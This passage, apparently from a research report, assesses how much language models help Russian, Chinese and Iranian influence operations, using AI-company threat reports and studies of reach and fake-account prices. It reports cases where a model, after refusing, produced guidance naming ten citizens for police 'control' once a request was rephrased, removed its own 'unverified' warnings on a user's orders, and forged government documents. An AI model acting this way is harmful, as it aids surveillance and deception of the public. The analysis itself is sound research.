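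Access to these accounts doesn't guarantee readers either. REST Media, a site linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar, used the same distribution channels, but most of its articles had fewer than 1,000 views, according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*.

Total views of Storm-1516's false claims have grown with the number of claims. Huet and colleagues counted 12 claims about France and Germany in the first half of 2025, with 97 million views on X, and 18 in the second half, with 147 million. That is about 8 million views per claim in both periods. If the extra claims had only competed for the same readers, the average should have fallen. Storm-1516's output may therefore have limited its reach, though the operators could also have paid for more amplification, and the view counts include repeat views and views by fake accounts.

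It is unclear how much of the increase came from AI. The operation's videos use AI-processed sound and images, which may save more work than AI-written filler does. But VIGINUM found amateur actors in some of the videos, so people still did part of the production. The operation used to rely on invented local sites full of AI-generated articles, but since July 2025 it has repeatedly impersonated real news outlets. Views per claim stayed about the same after the change, which suggests the invented sites were not essential to the operation's reach.

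### State newsrooms and a radio station

Russian state media already have audiences, so they don't need to pay for access to them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described four users who had made its language model, Claude, part of the editorial work of Russian state outlets. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and at RIA Novosti, a state news agency. A contractor produced articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of another state outlet used Claude for tickers, captions and voiceover scripts, and at least one piece went on air.

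The influence operation was the covert effort to make Russian claims look independent, not the propaganda that RT and Sputnik, which are openly Russian, published under their own names. For example, the Moldovan editor's stories appeared at several outlets in succession, so that each seemed to confirm the others. In one Russian state-media case, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as confirmed.

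Anthropic says that Claude raised each worker's output well beyond what that person could have produced alone. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures from before the workers adopted Claude and could not determine what share of the outlets' output passed through it. A Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views. A single post is weak evidence of a global broadcaster's reach, and a post by a human editor might have drawn just as many views.

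In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operator supplied the topics and pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts that sounded like the work of a Central African journalist. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, the influence branch that Wagner left behind.

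The station also got its material onto the national broadcaster by offering places in a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime. A language model can write scripts but can't provide those places. Anthropic's Category Four rating is based on the daily broadcasts and the pickup by local news outlets.

Claude may have made a bigger difference inside the station, where the operator used it to score employees' articles, partly on their politics, and to recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. This way, a foreign manager could supervise local writers closely without hiring another trusted editor. The operator also used Claude to forge government documents, but it refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

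### Which language skills were scarce

Machine translation was free long before DCWeekly adopted a language model, so only the model's improvement over it counts as uplift. An editor still has to fix the tone of a machine translation, add the slant and write a headline. A language model can do all of this at once and adapt the result to a regional dialect. DCWeekly could already copy RT's English articles without translation, but the model made Russian-language material easy to use as well.

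Models replace different skills in different operations. RT already had an English-language newsroom, and Sputnik already had editors for its Spanish and Moldovan services. The former editor of Sputnik Moldova already understood Moldovan news, so the main gain from using Claude was probably time. Dougan could write English himself, but a small team in Moscow would have had more trouble finding reliable writers of Swahili. CopyCop's new sites in 2025 included pages in Swahili, Turkish and Ukrainian, which the network had not used before.

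Armenian language skills also seem to have been scarce. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined Armenian articles on sites associated with Storm-1516. The articles were fluent but contained stray Russian words, including the verb that Russian journalists use for "stated" and the word for "headquarters" with an Armenian ending. DFRLab found no similar errors at mainstream Armenian outlets and concluded that the operators were probably Russian speakers relying on automated translation. The sites probably published without a fluent Armenian editor, who would have caught these mistakes.

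Most of the visible audience, however, was for English posts. DFRLab studied 15 campaigns about Armenia that drew 149.5 million views on X. English posts accounted for 91% of those views, and only two campaigns included any posts in Armenian. Readers liked, shared or replied about once for every 850 views. More than half of the stories first appeared in Turkish outlets with real audiences, although DFRLab did not establish that those outlets were knowingly involved.

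Figures from X may miss local readers. In Hungary, the operators used English-language sites for a global audience on X and bought Facebook ads that led to Hungarian-language sites. gnidaproject saw a similar pattern in Armenia. Translation has let the network publish in more languages, but there is little evidence of how many people read those sites.

Fluent text does not guarantee that a story will interest its target audience. A French official told Huet and colleagues that Storm-1516's operators read the French press and had a fairly nuanced understanding of the country's debates. A model can help by summarising foreign news, but someone still has to judge which rumour will spread and when to release it.

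### What a model adds to an existing channel

The value of extra output depends on the channel. Once Radio Lengo Songo has filled its daily schedule, more scripts can't increase its audience, so a model can help mainly by reducing labour, tightening control over staff or improving the programmes. A website or Telegram channel can publish any amount, but its subscribers will read only some of it. Storm-1516 can invent more stories, but it still needs accounts to spread each one.

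Speed may matter more than volume. Storm-1516 published a false story about the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, two days before parliament passed a budget that increased aid to Ukraine. A newsroom that can translate and adapt a story within minutes is more likely to publish while people are still discussing the event. None of these cases shows how much publishing faster increases the audience.

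The DCWeekly survey, the only direct test of persuasion among these cases, found the model's articles no more persuasive than the ones they replaced. If current models do no better in practice, a newsroom that adopts one can publish more, in more languages and with fewer staff, but its influence will depend mostly on its existing audience. An established outlet could still gain a lot in absolute terms if a model made its scripts even slightly more persuasive, because those scripts would reach everyone who already listens.

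## Seven posts from one prompt: followers, fake accounts and reach

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI traced posts from a single ChatGPT prompt to accounts with audiences of very different sizes. This makes the case a small natural experiment, because audience size varied while the model and prompt stayed the same. OpenAI linked the user who entered the prompt to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

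### The Rybar batch

The prompt produced seven posts. OpenAI found six of them on X, each published by a different account, and none of the accounts declared a connection to Rybar. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that how widely each post was seen probably depended on the account's follower count rather than on the use of a model to write it.

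The numbers mostly fit this explanation. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, so its post would have drawn about 41,000 views if views rose in proportion to followers. It drew about 3.6 times that many, and the wording, the timing or X's recommendations could explain the difference.

The wording could also have mattered more than this suggests, because the seven posts differed and the most viewed may have been the best written. But a post that succeeds because of its wording usually spreads well beyond the account's followers. This one had about one view for every four followers, so the followers alone could account for all its views.

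Nobody assigned the posts to accounts at random either. An operator may have saved the best text for the biggest account, and OpenAI could not confirm how the posts got from ChatGPT to X. Large accounts also tend to be older and more active than small ones, so the apparent effect of follower count may partly reflect those differences. OpenAI published only the highest and lowest view counts, so the pattern across all six posts may be less clear than those two figures suggest. It also counted followers on 26 January 2026 rather than on the day of posting.

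Some of the top post's 150,000 views may be fake. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement on seven platforms and found that €10 was enough for about 156,000 views on X. Anyone could therefore have bought all of those views for €10. There is no evidence that anyone did, but 150,000 views don't necessarily mean that 150,000 people saw the post.

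Even a perfect version of this experiment would not measure uplift, because a model wrote all six posts. Comparing model-written and human-written posts from the same account would be more useful. The data may exist, since the accounts also seem to have published material that OpenAI's models did not produce, but OpenAI reported no such comparison. The batch does show that adequate text was not enough to get the smallest account many views. Its post came from the same prompt as the most successful one and got 57 views.

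The model saved Rybar very little money on this batch. At Musser's average of 44 cents a post, a human writer would have cost about $3 for all seven. The model may have helped more by making several accounts sound like different people. In another batch, one user generated posts that four Telegram channels published. Two of those posts quoted the other two, which made the channels appear to be picking up one another's views.

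### What Rybar offered its clients

The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. In another prompt, the user asked the model to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The user also discussed an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked about elections in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched options for Madagascar that included inflaming street protests.

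The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. That would pay for almost 1.4 million human-written posts at 44 cents each, far more than any of these plans seemed to need. OpenAI gives no breakdown of the budget, but Rybar was mostly offering access to audiences, outlets and people on the ground. Only the website would have needed a lot of writing, so cheaper text would have saved only a little of the budget.

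These were sales documents, and OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched them. It also did not see any mainstream news outlet amplify the posts it had traced. It still rated the operation at the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because its content had spread widely across X and Telegram, where many of the accounts had tens of thousands of followers.

### How unevenly Russian posts spread in 2016

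A few accounts already supplied most of an operation's reach when people wrote all the posts. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 Americans several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts of everyone the respondents followed on Twitter. They searched these 1.2 billion posts for material from accounts Twitter had identified as part of foreign influence campaigns.

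One percent of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in people's timelines. If the Internet Research Agency had used a language model to double the output of the other 99%, and their exposure had doubled too, total exposure would have risen by only 11%. Doubling the exposure of the top 1% would have raised it by 89%.

One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Exposure to posts from American news media was much less concentrated, with the top 1% accounting for 24%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. These Republicans were already likely to support Donald Trump, the candidate the agency favoured.

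Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the election, but these posts were a small part of what most people saw. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's timeline contained no Russian posts.

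Most of these exposures came from ordinary users who retweeted the agency's posts. By election day, retweets made up 75% to 80% of exposures. Language models could therefore extend an operation's reach by writing posts that more people want to share, because shared posts can travel well beyond the account's own followers. But an account with no followers has nobody to see a post and share it first.

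Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's political attitudes or votes. For 17 of 18 measures of attitudes and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They estimated a shift in the vote of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards. These estimates depend heavily on the few people with many Russian posts in their timelines, and nobody knows which of the posts they read. The study also covers only Twitter. Still, if the original campaign had close to zero effect, using a model to double that effect would not have changed much.

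### More content without more readers

*Cheap Tricks*, Graphika's review of nine operations (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production but that few real people engaged with the results. Falsos Amigos, a network very likely based in China, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to republish articles from Chinese state television in several languages. A model wrote its summaries, but some of the pictures still carried the broadcaster's logo. The Russia-aligned Operation Undercut attacked Moldova's president with AI-generated cartoons before the 2025 parliamentary election. Almost all the engagement came from the operation's own accounts and other accounts that regularly amplify it.

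Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe stiff synthetic presenters, broken text and poor grammar, but current models make far fewer of these mistakes. Their finding that the operations struggled to attract an audience may last longer, because several of them, including Spamouflage, had this problem before they used generative AI, and adding a model did not solve it. The review has no before-and-after figures, so we can't tell whether it helped a little.

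Like takedown reports, the review over-represents operations that are easy to catch, and investigators named some of them after their clumsiness. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say they have not seen compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale AI campaign, but this is evidence against such campaigns only to the extent that investigators would have recognised one.

Engagement also differs from reach. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe CopyCop's engagement as minimal but note that the French agency VIGINUM considered the operation highly visible. Both can be true of a network with many unread websites and a few widely seen stories.

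The gap between views and engagement is especially wide for Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that promoted China and disparaged the United States. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute first exposed it in *Shadow Play* (2023). Since mid-2022 the channels had published more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers and gathered 730,000 subscribers and almost 120 million views, or about 27,000 views per video. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that some videos had no comments and that the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. They concluded that the channels had failed to gain organic engagement.

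ASPI was less sure. Its researchers saw signs of a genuine audience in the comments, and one channel had accepted money from American and Canadian companies, which presumably believed it had viewers. They said only YouTube could establish whether the views were real, inflated or a mixture. ASPI and Graphika may differ partly because they looked at different videos, since Graphika studied the network about two years later.

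The prices of fake engagement give some reason to trust comments more than views. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 study in which €10 bought about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments for a typical post. One fake comment therefore cost as much as 450 fake views. At that rate, all of Shadow Play's views would have cost about €13,000. An operator who bought only the cheapest engagement would get many views and hardly any comments, although plenty of real viewers also watch without commenting.

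### What a fake account costs

In December 2025, the Cambridge researchers published an index in *Science* of the prices that vendors charge to verify new accounts. Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The index covers more than 500 platforms in every country.

In the year to July 2025, verification cost an average of 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. In Japan it cost $4.93, partly because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers must show photo identification. The worldwide average was about 10 cents for an account on X or Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

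Verifying an American account therefore cost less than hiring a person to write a single post. Verifying a thousand would cost about $260 if every attempt worked, but many fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers have to pay for failures, each account verified through the first vendor costs almost five times the listed price, which is still not much for a state or a firm.

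Some of the demand seems to come from political operations, though we can't identify the buyers from prices alone. In the month before 61 national elections, prices in the countries voting rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps can reveal the country of a user's phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where someone with an account registered in one country can easily pose as a user in another.

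Keeping an account is harder than opening one. Five weeks after buying engagement, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the roughly 30,000 fake accounts that had delivered it. Platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of them, up from about 13% in the previous year's experiment. X had removed 82% and TikTok only 4%. If X kept removing such accounts at the same rate, only about one in 7,500 would last six months. A carefully run persona would probably have better odds, because these were spam accounts and platforms tend to remove the most obvious ones first.

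An operator can replace a banned account for a few cents, but the new account won't have the old one's followers. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to polish a report on the campaign against a Japanese politician recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. None of the campaign's videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. Removal does the most damage when an account has taken months to build, so an operation with a few established accounts has more to lose than one with thousands of empty ones.

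New accounts that survive may not do much better. In October 2025, the operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina registered Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. These pages typically had a few hundred followers and drew fewer than ten reactions per post. A Russian operation in Africa had one page with about 3,000 followers and three new ones with almost none. One of its pages, Kenya Watchtower, had previously been called Farmtown5, which suggests the operators acquired it from someone else. Both operations had more success with articles in real news outlets.

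A language model can write a plausible biography for a persona, give each account a different voice and keep it posting about ordinary subjects, all of which used to take staff time. But it can't give an account years of history or people who chose to follow it. An operator who already has those things can use a model's output immediately, while a newcomer has to buy them, build them or find a way to do without them.

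### Reaching people without followers

Advertising is one way to buy reach. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements from fake accounts they had bought and received 206,234 views, more than Rybar's best post in the batch, at about €0.63 per thousand views. The advertisements attracted only 200 likes, about one for every thousand views. They were also not political, so they did not have to pass the stricter rules that many platforms apply to political advertising. Even a small group can afford this kind of reach, as long as the platform does not notice who is buying it.

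Fake accounts can also reply to people who already have an audience. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared recent networks with older ones for the NATO-affiliated study. The older accounts mostly interacted with one another, while newer ones comment under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians, using models to write short replies that match the topic and language of the conversation. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles in the online discussion as fake. Many of the fake profiles shifted blame away from Russia or attacked Polish leaders.

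Better text could increase reach here, because a reply that fits the discussion is more likely to stay up and be read. If 1% of the people who saw a post with 150,000 views read a reply beneath it, the reply would have 1,500 readers, compared with the 57 views of Rybar's smallest account. However, Cyabra did not report how many people read the replies, and the replies still need an audience that cares about the subject. In the Argentinian case, two accounts complained about coverage of the alleged cult leader under an Instagram post in which *Rolling Stone* promoted a musician, and one reader replied "eh????".

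Video recommendations are the strongest reason to doubt that reach depends on followers. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels that published AI-made news in English and Russian, mixing real events with invented ones such as the complete destruction of the Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv. Together they had almost 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views. DFRLab believes that YouTube's recommendations brought some channels an audience well beyond their subscribers.

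If a platform recommends videos from unknown channels, posting more videos can be enough to reach more people. Suppose one video in a thousand catches on and gets 500,000 views, while the rest get almost none. Each video then gets about 500 views on average. Someone who makes 20 videos a month would have a hit about every four years, while someone who uses AI to make 400 would have one every two or three months. A lone operator could gain as much from this as a government ministry, if the videos are good enough and YouTube doesn't remove the channel.

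The 1.8 billion views are weak evidence of how large this gain is. One channel accounts for more than a billion of them. Some of the channels are years old, the oldest from 2007, and DFRLab suspects their operators turned them into content farms in 2025. Their lifetime totals include any views from before then. Individual videos ranged from a handful of views to several million, and some of the views may be fake.

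It is also unclear whether the channels were trying to influence anyone. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the operators received any of the money. Several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then moved to Ukraine and later to Iran, as if looking for whatever drew the most viewers. Someone who only wants advertising income can change subjects much more freely than a government that wants Armenians to hear a particular claim before an election.

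## Chinese and Iranian state offices: what large staffs use models for

Chinese law enforcement runs covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad under the name "cyber special operations". Much of what outsiders know about them comes from one person associated with the police, who used ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports until OpenAI banned the account. The user said that one province had 300 operators and that other provinces had equivalent teams. OpenAI concluded that the programme employs at least hundreds of people and runs thousands of fake accounts. An organisation of this size already has people to write its posts, so generating text with a model should help it less than it would help a small group.

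### An office with plenty of writers

The user referred to more than 100 tactics. Some spread a message, for example through negative stories about a critic. Operators used others to wear critics down, for example by trolling their posts, hacking their livestreams or filing false complaints to get their accounts suspended.

According to one update, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments, and some of that engagement may have come from the operation's own accounts.

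Writing 50,000 posts is a small job for an office like this. At the 200 comments a shift that the Russian outfit Cyber Front Z demanded, 300 people could write them in a day, and 30 could in less than two weeks. At Musser's average of 44 cents a post, the writing would cost about $22,000, and a reliable model would save about $15,000 of that. The operators also made millions of posts on Chinese networks, so they had other writing to do. But a shortage of text is unlikely to be why 99.7% of the foreign posts didn't spread.

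The teams used AI anyway, for monitoring, profiling, translation, content and internal documents. In one monthly report, the user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. All three models can run on an organisation's own machines.

At least part of this programme is older than the models. The user described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI had already linked that website to Spamouflage in 2024. Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023. The operation, also known as Dragonbridge, has been active since at least 2017, and Google still considers it the most prolific pro-Chinese operation it tracks, according to a Reuters article in BusinessWorld.

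### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a plan with six elements:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- sending complaints about her stance on immigration to Japanese politicians from email accounts that posed as foreign residents
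- stirring up anger over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs to distract from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user came back with a status report on the campaign, which followed the first five elements and left out Inner Mongolia. The operators also claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for support.

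OpenAI searched for the hashtags in the status report and found memes on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing illustrations. The most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Posts on X typically had no likes, replies or shares, and no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views by 28 November. OpenAI probably missed some of the material, because by the operators' own count platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which would have left those accounts little time to find readers.

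The campaign also included a small, unplanned test of whether better language helps. Its first hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", was awkward Japanese, and in November the operators switched to a more idiomatic version. They posted the same video on YouTube three times, once with an English title, once with the first hashtag and once with the corrected one, and all three copies got almost no views. The corrected copy had been up for only ten days when OpenAI checked, but the channel had no audience to notice the better wording.

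### What the refusal reveals about uplift

The uplift from ChatGPT is the reach the campaign would have had with ChatGPT's help minus its reach with whatever other models the operators used, because another model was their next best option. The uplift from those other models is the campaign's reach with them minus the reach it would have had with no generative model.

OpenAI observed only O, so the refusal does not directly measure either difference, but there is good reason to think that C − O was small. The operators launched the campaign within about two weeks and closely followed the plan they had already written. ChatGPT might have improved that plan, but it could not have given new accounts any followers.

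We can't infer O − N from the refusal, because the operators never went without AI. On one Pixiv account, four of the five cartoons were labeled as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Without an image model, someone would have had to draw them, so models may have saved the office some work on this campaign. But reach can't be negative, so O − N can't be larger than O, and O was tiny in the posts OpenAI found. Models therefore can't have brought those posts more than a handful of readers. A campaign with better distribution could gain far more from the same models.

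OpenAI learned that the campaign had survived the refusal when the user returned for help polishing a status report. Someone who gave up after a refusal would have had nothing to report, so the cases we hear about are likely to be those in which the operator found a substitute.

Substituting one model for another seems to be common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operators who use several models, including a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other models. Sometimes an operator doesn't need to switch. Anthropic describes a user linked to Chinese security organs who asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request it produced guidance naming ten private citizens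 for the police to "control".

### More accounts before Japan's election

Takaichi faced many more hostile accounts before the general election of 8 February 2026, which she won in a landslide. *Nikkei* counted about 400 with links to China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* cited an analysis that found about 3,000, all created between 19 and 24 January (Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election*). The two counts may overlap, and neither links the accounts to the police programme.

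FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes a network of more than 330 accounts, which the think tank considers very likely Chinese and similar to Spamouflage. China's embassy in Washington called the analysis groundless. Thirty-five of the network's X accounts attacked Takaichi. One post accusing her of belonging to a cult had only two likes but more than 1,000 views.

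The network did better with posts blaming Donald Trump for America's fentanyl crisis. Six accounts, each with fewer than ten followers, drew nearly 18,000 views in total. Other fake accounts had replied to such posts and reposted them in bulk, which FDD believes pushed them into real users' feeds. Accounts without a following can reach people this way, and a language model can write the replies cheaply, though FDD did not report that one had. But the total includes the fake accounts' own views, and buying 18,000 views on X would cost a little over one euro at the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid.

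In the same election, a YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics drew nearly six million views, according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*. Hundreds of police operators had image models, but they evidently had trouble making anything that Japanese viewers wanted to watch, or getting it recommended to them.

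According to ASPI's *Normalising disinformation*, Beijing relied heavily on fake accounts in earlier campaigns but turned increasingly to state media and diplomats' accounts in its 2025 messaging against Japan. ASPI thinks these open channels give the messages more scale and legitimacy. If so, Beijing was trying to gain audience and credibility, which it could not have gained by producing more text.

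### Data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They generated English comments, comic strips and edited pictures blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. Fake accounts posted this material on X beside links to genuine news stories. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and wrote messages urging a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube audience to criticise American policy.

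Much of their other work was clerical. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and used it to extract usernames and format data for worksheets. They also had it edit work reports, including a detailed plan for Facebook. The plan called for believable personas with everyday interests, backup accounts, and a combination of ordinary posts and paid advertising. The operators clearly knew that distribution was a problem, but the plan doesn't show that they had built an audience.

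The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", made short comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. The users asked that the cartoons show Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify their employer. They also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" online. It gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

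OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest level on the Breakout Scale, and found that most posts had little or no engagement, but it gave no view counts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres, and accounts connected to the second group had spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. These are reasons for caution about OpenAI's interpretation of the operators' aims, though a company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to rate it so low.

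Both groups used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, even though capable Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not determine why. The users most likely found ChatGPT better or more convenient for these tasks, which would mean that it offers some uplift even to actors with alternatives. The uplift in reach was still close to zero, because so few people read the posts.

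### Three Iranian institutions

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three Iranian state-aligned accounts, each run by someone working within or for a different institution. The first institution was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry and works through cultural attachés abroad. The second was a regional Islamic Propaganda Office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third was the Bina Cultural Observatory, which is part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

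The users had Claude do the work of an administrative department, such as producing operating manuals, persona systems, databases of targets and schedules for amplifying posts. For the culture ministry's organisation, it wrote a nine-part portfolio for influence abroad and complete organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The users also had Claude turn intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, with plans to expand to 20, and make some of the material look as if foreign writers had written it.

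Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed programme office. The languages make this plausible, since few offices can write in Urdu, Malay and Spanish as well as Farsi. But this is an estimate of the labour needed to produce the same documents, and the institutions might have managed with fewer or shorter ones. A nine-part portfolio also affects the public only if someone carries it out. Anthropic has no record of how these offices worked before they used Claude, so we can't tell how many of the plans replaced existing work.

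The Mashhad command room also had its own people and channels. Its leaders ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. They paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because its content appeared on several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards on the Iranian messaging app Eitaa. Followers of those channels probably already agreed with much of the message. The rating is therefore evidence that the operation had distribution, but not that Claude brought it a new audience.

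### Where labour was scarce

Large state offices can use generative AI for work that grows with the amount of material online, such as reading foreign news, tracking thousands of accounts and writing reports for superiors. Even a staff of 300 can't follow every dissident in every language. These offices seem to gain little from using models to write posts, because they already had enough people to do that, and the reach figures for the Chinese cases support this.

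The best evidence that models save this kind of labour comes from surveillance, which isn't itself an influence operation but helps an office decide whom to attack. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Musser had speculated that departments whose standing depends on headcount might resist such cuts, but this one apparently did not. Anthropic gives no staff numbers and does not assess the quality of the investigations. Another office, a local state security bureau, used Claude for daily briefings on overseas dissidents and turned the workflow into a manual on using AI.

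These examples may exaggerate how much of the states' use of AI is administrative, because an office could produce its posts on local models, which American companies can't monitor, and use ChatGPT for paperwork. None of the Takaichi posts that OpenAI found appeared to come from its models, which fits this explanation. But the police user's reports mentioned that locally run AI was also used for monitoring, profiling and documentation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) had also described people apparently linked to Chinese government entities using ChatGPT for profiling and bureaucratic tasks.

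In OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, argues that low engagement is irrelevant in the police case. Baker proposes judging such programmes by their "institutional capacity", meaning their teams, accounts and routines. This is useful for describing a threat but a poor measure of how much AI helps. Capacity is what an office puts into its work, so a large bureaucracy would score highly even if it achieved nothing. The Chinese programme could also have had most of this capacity without AI.

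Baker is more convincing about harassment, where reach is the wrong measure. An operator who wants to silence someone needs only that person, or a platform's moderators, to react. The police user described a campaign against Hui Bo, a dissident with about 11,000 followers on X. Operators posted abusive replies, provoked Hui into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's responses. They also created dozens of accounts that copied Hui's name and picture. In late November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted the real account and that a search for Hui's name returned impostors first. An abusive reply that nobody shared would rate very low on the Breakout Scale, even if it helped cut a critic off from readers.

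OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction. Hui's account was still active, as was that of Li Ying, a better-known dissident whom the same programme had targeted. The user also claimed that other dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. If that is true, the programme affected dissidents more than it affected the Japanese public.

It is much less clear how much of this effect depends on AI. Fake obituaries and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian spread online in August 2023, before either of the Chinese language models the user named existed. The user later described police operators spreading this same material. Officers don't need a language model to put up hostile posters near a critic's family home or pose as American immigration officials. The user did mention AI-generated screenshots as false evidence for some complaints, which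 would spare operators from forging them by hand.

Models probably help more with choosing targets. One of two Iranian units linked to the security services used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A state that can arrest people or put pressure on their relatives can do much more harm with that list than a lone operator, who could do little more than send insults.

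## Russian, Iranian and Emirati front organisations

An operation that has no audience can try to use somebody else's by setting up a front organisation. This is a seemingly independent body, such as a think tank or news site, that the operation secretly controls. An editor or official who would ignore a week-old account on X may well answer an email from a research centre. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation with a research centre and an Iranian one with a group of invented journalists. Other operators exposed in 2026 used a made-up scholar, a sham think tank and the identity of a real NGO.

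### A research centre with real researchers

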